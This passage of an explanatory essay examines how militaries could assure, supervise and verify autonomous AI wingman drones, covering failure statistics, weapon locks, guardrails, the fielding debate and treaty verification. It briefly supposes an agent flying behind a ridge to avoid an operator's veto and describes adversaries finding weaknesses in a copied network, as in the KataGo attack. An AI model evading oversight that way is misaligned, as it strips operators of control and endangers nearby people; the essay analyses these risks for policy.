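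The locks improve these figures for the most serious failures. If nine in ten of those failures would involve releasing a weapon without a command, and the lock stops all of those releases, 3,000 clean sorties support an upper limit of one serious failure every ten days. Testers would need separate evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, perhaps from simulated sorties in which they record the network's outputs before the lock blocks them.

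A deployed fleet also gathers evidence quickly, flying 3,000 sorties in three days. After a year without a failure, its record would be better than almost any test programme could produce. But the people near the wingmen bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### When a surprise is the right move

The test pilot in War on the Rocks thinks the military's attitude to unexpected behaviour is out of date. Aircrews usually assume that a surprise means a malfunction, which makes sense for software that follows written rules. But an agent may find a good solution that its supervisor didn't anticipate, so treating every surprise as an error loses much of the benefit of using one. In his example, an operator removes one corner of a patrol area, and the agent cuts across instead of flying along the boundary, to cover more ground.

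He wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents that applies across different aircraft. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for people. For example, an agent trained in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission there than to the same mission in an area with another shape. He also wants operators to judge risks by probability instead of instinct, and to compare the situations they expect that day with those the agent encountered in training.

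If a good surprise is worth 1 point and a bad one loses 50, the operator should let surprises go ahead only when fewer than about 2% are bad. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would have to examine about 150 surprises and find none bad. This is feasible for routine manoeuvres, but much harder for rare events such as an evasive turn close to a friendly aircraft.

His argument is persuasive for flying, but extending it to obedience would be dangerous. An operator who has learned to trust odd manoeuvres may be slower to notice an agent flying behind a ridge to avoid a veto. Under the first three claims, the agent could still fly in surprising ways as long as it stays inside the boundary, obeys aborts and fires only on command. He seems to accept something like this, since he expects that agents may one day control whole flights "except for target selection and weapon employment".

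### Whether to field the agent

People who favour fielding agents with bounded assurance argue that delay is also dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. But a Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

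Camacho treats a neural network as an inherently uncertain component and would surround it with guardrails that check its inputs and outputs. If uncertainty gets too high, the system falls back on fixed rules or returns control to a person. For an agent that learns in the field, he describes running two copies, one flying while the other learns, and swapping them only after the learning copy meets defined standards. He works for a company that sells software-testing tools, so he has an interest in recommending more testing. But the approach is sound for anything the guardrails can measure, and it doesn't require anyone to know the network's goal.

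The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, adds that the military should accredit models for particular uses. He compares a model without suitable checks to the torpedo in *The Hunt for Red October* that destroys its own submarine after the captain disables the safeties. The military might thus accredit a wingman to escort tankers over the sea, but require new evidence before letting it hunt missile sites near a town.

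Bounded assurance depends on people continuing to check the agent after delivery, and there are signs that they may not. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage.

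Opponents want to bar learned policies from using force, or at least to keep people in charge of every lethal decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with the group, warned that it could make these weapons easier to develop. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand objected on moral grounds in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." A lower failure rate wouldn't address her objection, because even an agent that never made a mistake would have no conscience.

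Others object mainly to the risk. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers of any revision that shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result. The Go experiments make the threat of manipulation more credible because they show that an opponent looking for a weakness can succeed with a small one.

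While the link is good, supporters and opponents of autonomy could accept much the same wingman, one that flies itself while a person authorises each strike through the lock. If the link fails, supporters would let the agent continue within limits set earlier, while opponents would have it turn back. On the evidence so far, turning back is much easier to verify. Letting the agent continue requires confidence in how it chooses targets under jamming, where test data is scarcest and an enemy has most influence over what it sees.

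It is also unclear which software counts as part of the weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so software that finds and ranks targets for people may not have to meet its strictest requirements. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. If an operator approves every target such software proposes, a lock on the weapon protects much less than one would expect from the proof.

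### Checking another state's agents

A government that accepted strict limits on its own agents would want to know that its rivals had done the same. Help Net Security compares this problem with verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, but inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they emitted. A network's parameters have no comparable physical signature. Two drones with identical hardware could carry different policies, and the difference might be a file that someone can replace in minutes.

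States could let inspectors examine parameters, code, training data and logs, with protections for secrets. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a file, could then show that a drone carried the policy the inspectors had approved. But inspectors would need trustworthy hardware in the drone to report the fingerprint, and assurance that nobody changed the file after they left. They would also face every difficulty that the drone's creators face in predicting what the policy will do.

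Another proposal is to monitor computing power, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This might work for the largest language models, which need enormous data centres, but it seems much less suitable for small flight controllers. Langosco and colleagues trained each of their game-playing agents in only about 30 hours, and even a far more demanding combat agent might not stand out from ordinary civilian computing.

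Agreement would be hard to reach in any case. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the Biological Weapons Convention has lacked a working verification system for decades. The Harvard clinic notes that the United States, China, Russia and several other states developing autonomous weapons have resisted calls for a binding treaty on these weapons.

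Openness could also make the weapons more vulnerable. The researchers who beat KataGo trained their adversary against a copy of its network. If a state gave a rival full access to its wingman's parameters to let the rival check the wingman's limits, the rival could also use them to search for a way to defeat it.
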